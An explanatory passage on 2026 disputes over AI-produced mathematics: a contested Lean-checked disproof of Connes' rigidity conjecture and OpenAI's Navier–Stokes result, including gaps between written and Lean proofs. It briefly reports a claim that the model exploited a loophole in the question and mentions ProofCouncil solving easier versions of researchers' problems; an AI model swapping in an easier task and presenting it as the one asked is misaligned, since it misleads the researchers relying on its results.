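In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Connes' rigidity conjecture was that, for infinite groups with two special properties, a certain algebra built from the group determines the group completely. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* describes OpenAI's disproof, which was among the ten results of August 2026. The disproof constructs infinitely many different groups that have both properties and all produce the same algebra.

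J. L. Nielsen soon published a paper calling the disproof invalid. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups had neither property. One of the properties, called ICC, requires every element $x$ except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form

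$$g x g^{-1}$$

for some $g$ in the group. An element that commutes with everything has only one conjugate, itself, so a group with such an element, other than the identity, can't be ICC. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's group had one, and that the part of the code that proves the ICC property deals with a transformed version of the group.

theHigherGeometer quotes an abstract in which Nielsen says that both objections also compile in Lean without errors. Lean therefore accepted both a proof that OpenAI's groups have the required properties and a proof that a group in the construction does not. Both proofs can be valid if they concern different groups or different definitions. In that case, the disagreement is about which formal description matches the intended mathematics, and running Lean again can't settle it.

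The evidence favours OpenAI. According to QbitAI's article, Nielsen concedes that whether the code covers every element of the final group depends on how two parts of the construction fit together, so the main objection is incomplete. The principal construction is sound, according to the one review that Sienicki and Sienicki examined. Like the reviewer who objected to the formula without its bar, Nielsen may have refuted something other than what OpenAI had proved.

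Nielsen's broader conclusion, that the conjecture remains open, is wrong in any case, because Zhou (2026) disproved it with a separate counterexample in *ICC property (T) groups without W$^*$-superrigidity*. Zhou gives one pair of groups, which is enough to refute the conjecture but doesn't confirm OpenAI's full result, an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so both disproofs drew on OpenAI's models, though the arguments are independent.

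### Two disputes over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (its resistance to flow) and $f$ an external force such as gravity. The question is whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

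The official problem offers four statements to prove. Proving A or B means showing that a flow with no external force always stays smooth, while proving C or D means showing that a flow can break down when a smooth external force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its system proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest. The system's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn it into Lean.

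A proof of C does not disprove A, because a fluid might break down under a carefully chosen force but never without one. Most specialists wanted to settle the version without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the most important problem is unsolved," though he accepted that the Clay problem was settled. Three other mathematicians had by then proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

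Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, did not object to the use of a force and told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Clay Institute has not yet decided about the prize. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the institute's rules require publication and then at least two years of scrutiny, and that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the money.

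By OpenAI's account, people gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents that succeeded answered the question they received. Howlett writes that the model found and exploited a loophole in the question, but the loophole was in the official wording. This differs from the cases in which ProofCouncil solved an easier version of a researcher's problem. Comparing OpenAI's Lean statement with statement C could not have revealed the difficulty, because the disagreement was about whether C was the right question.

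The other dispute concerned the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof can be correct even if the written argument it supposedly translates is wrong. They illustrate this with a false proof of a true statement, that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The false proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x = 0$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to write the false proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof. The Lean check therefore established the statement but gave no support to the original argument.

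They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using derivatives up to four orders higher, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The Lean version is weaker but evidently strong enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

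Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Their point matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because the Lean check may not cover it in the form they need. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but this doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular text. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the mismatch over derivatives in under four minutes, after the researchers told it which lemma worried them.

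A proof can also pass Lean before anyone has a useful explanation of it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge used AI models to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster told Scientific American that they had verified the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable. The two then began working through the proof step by step to write a version other researchers could follow.
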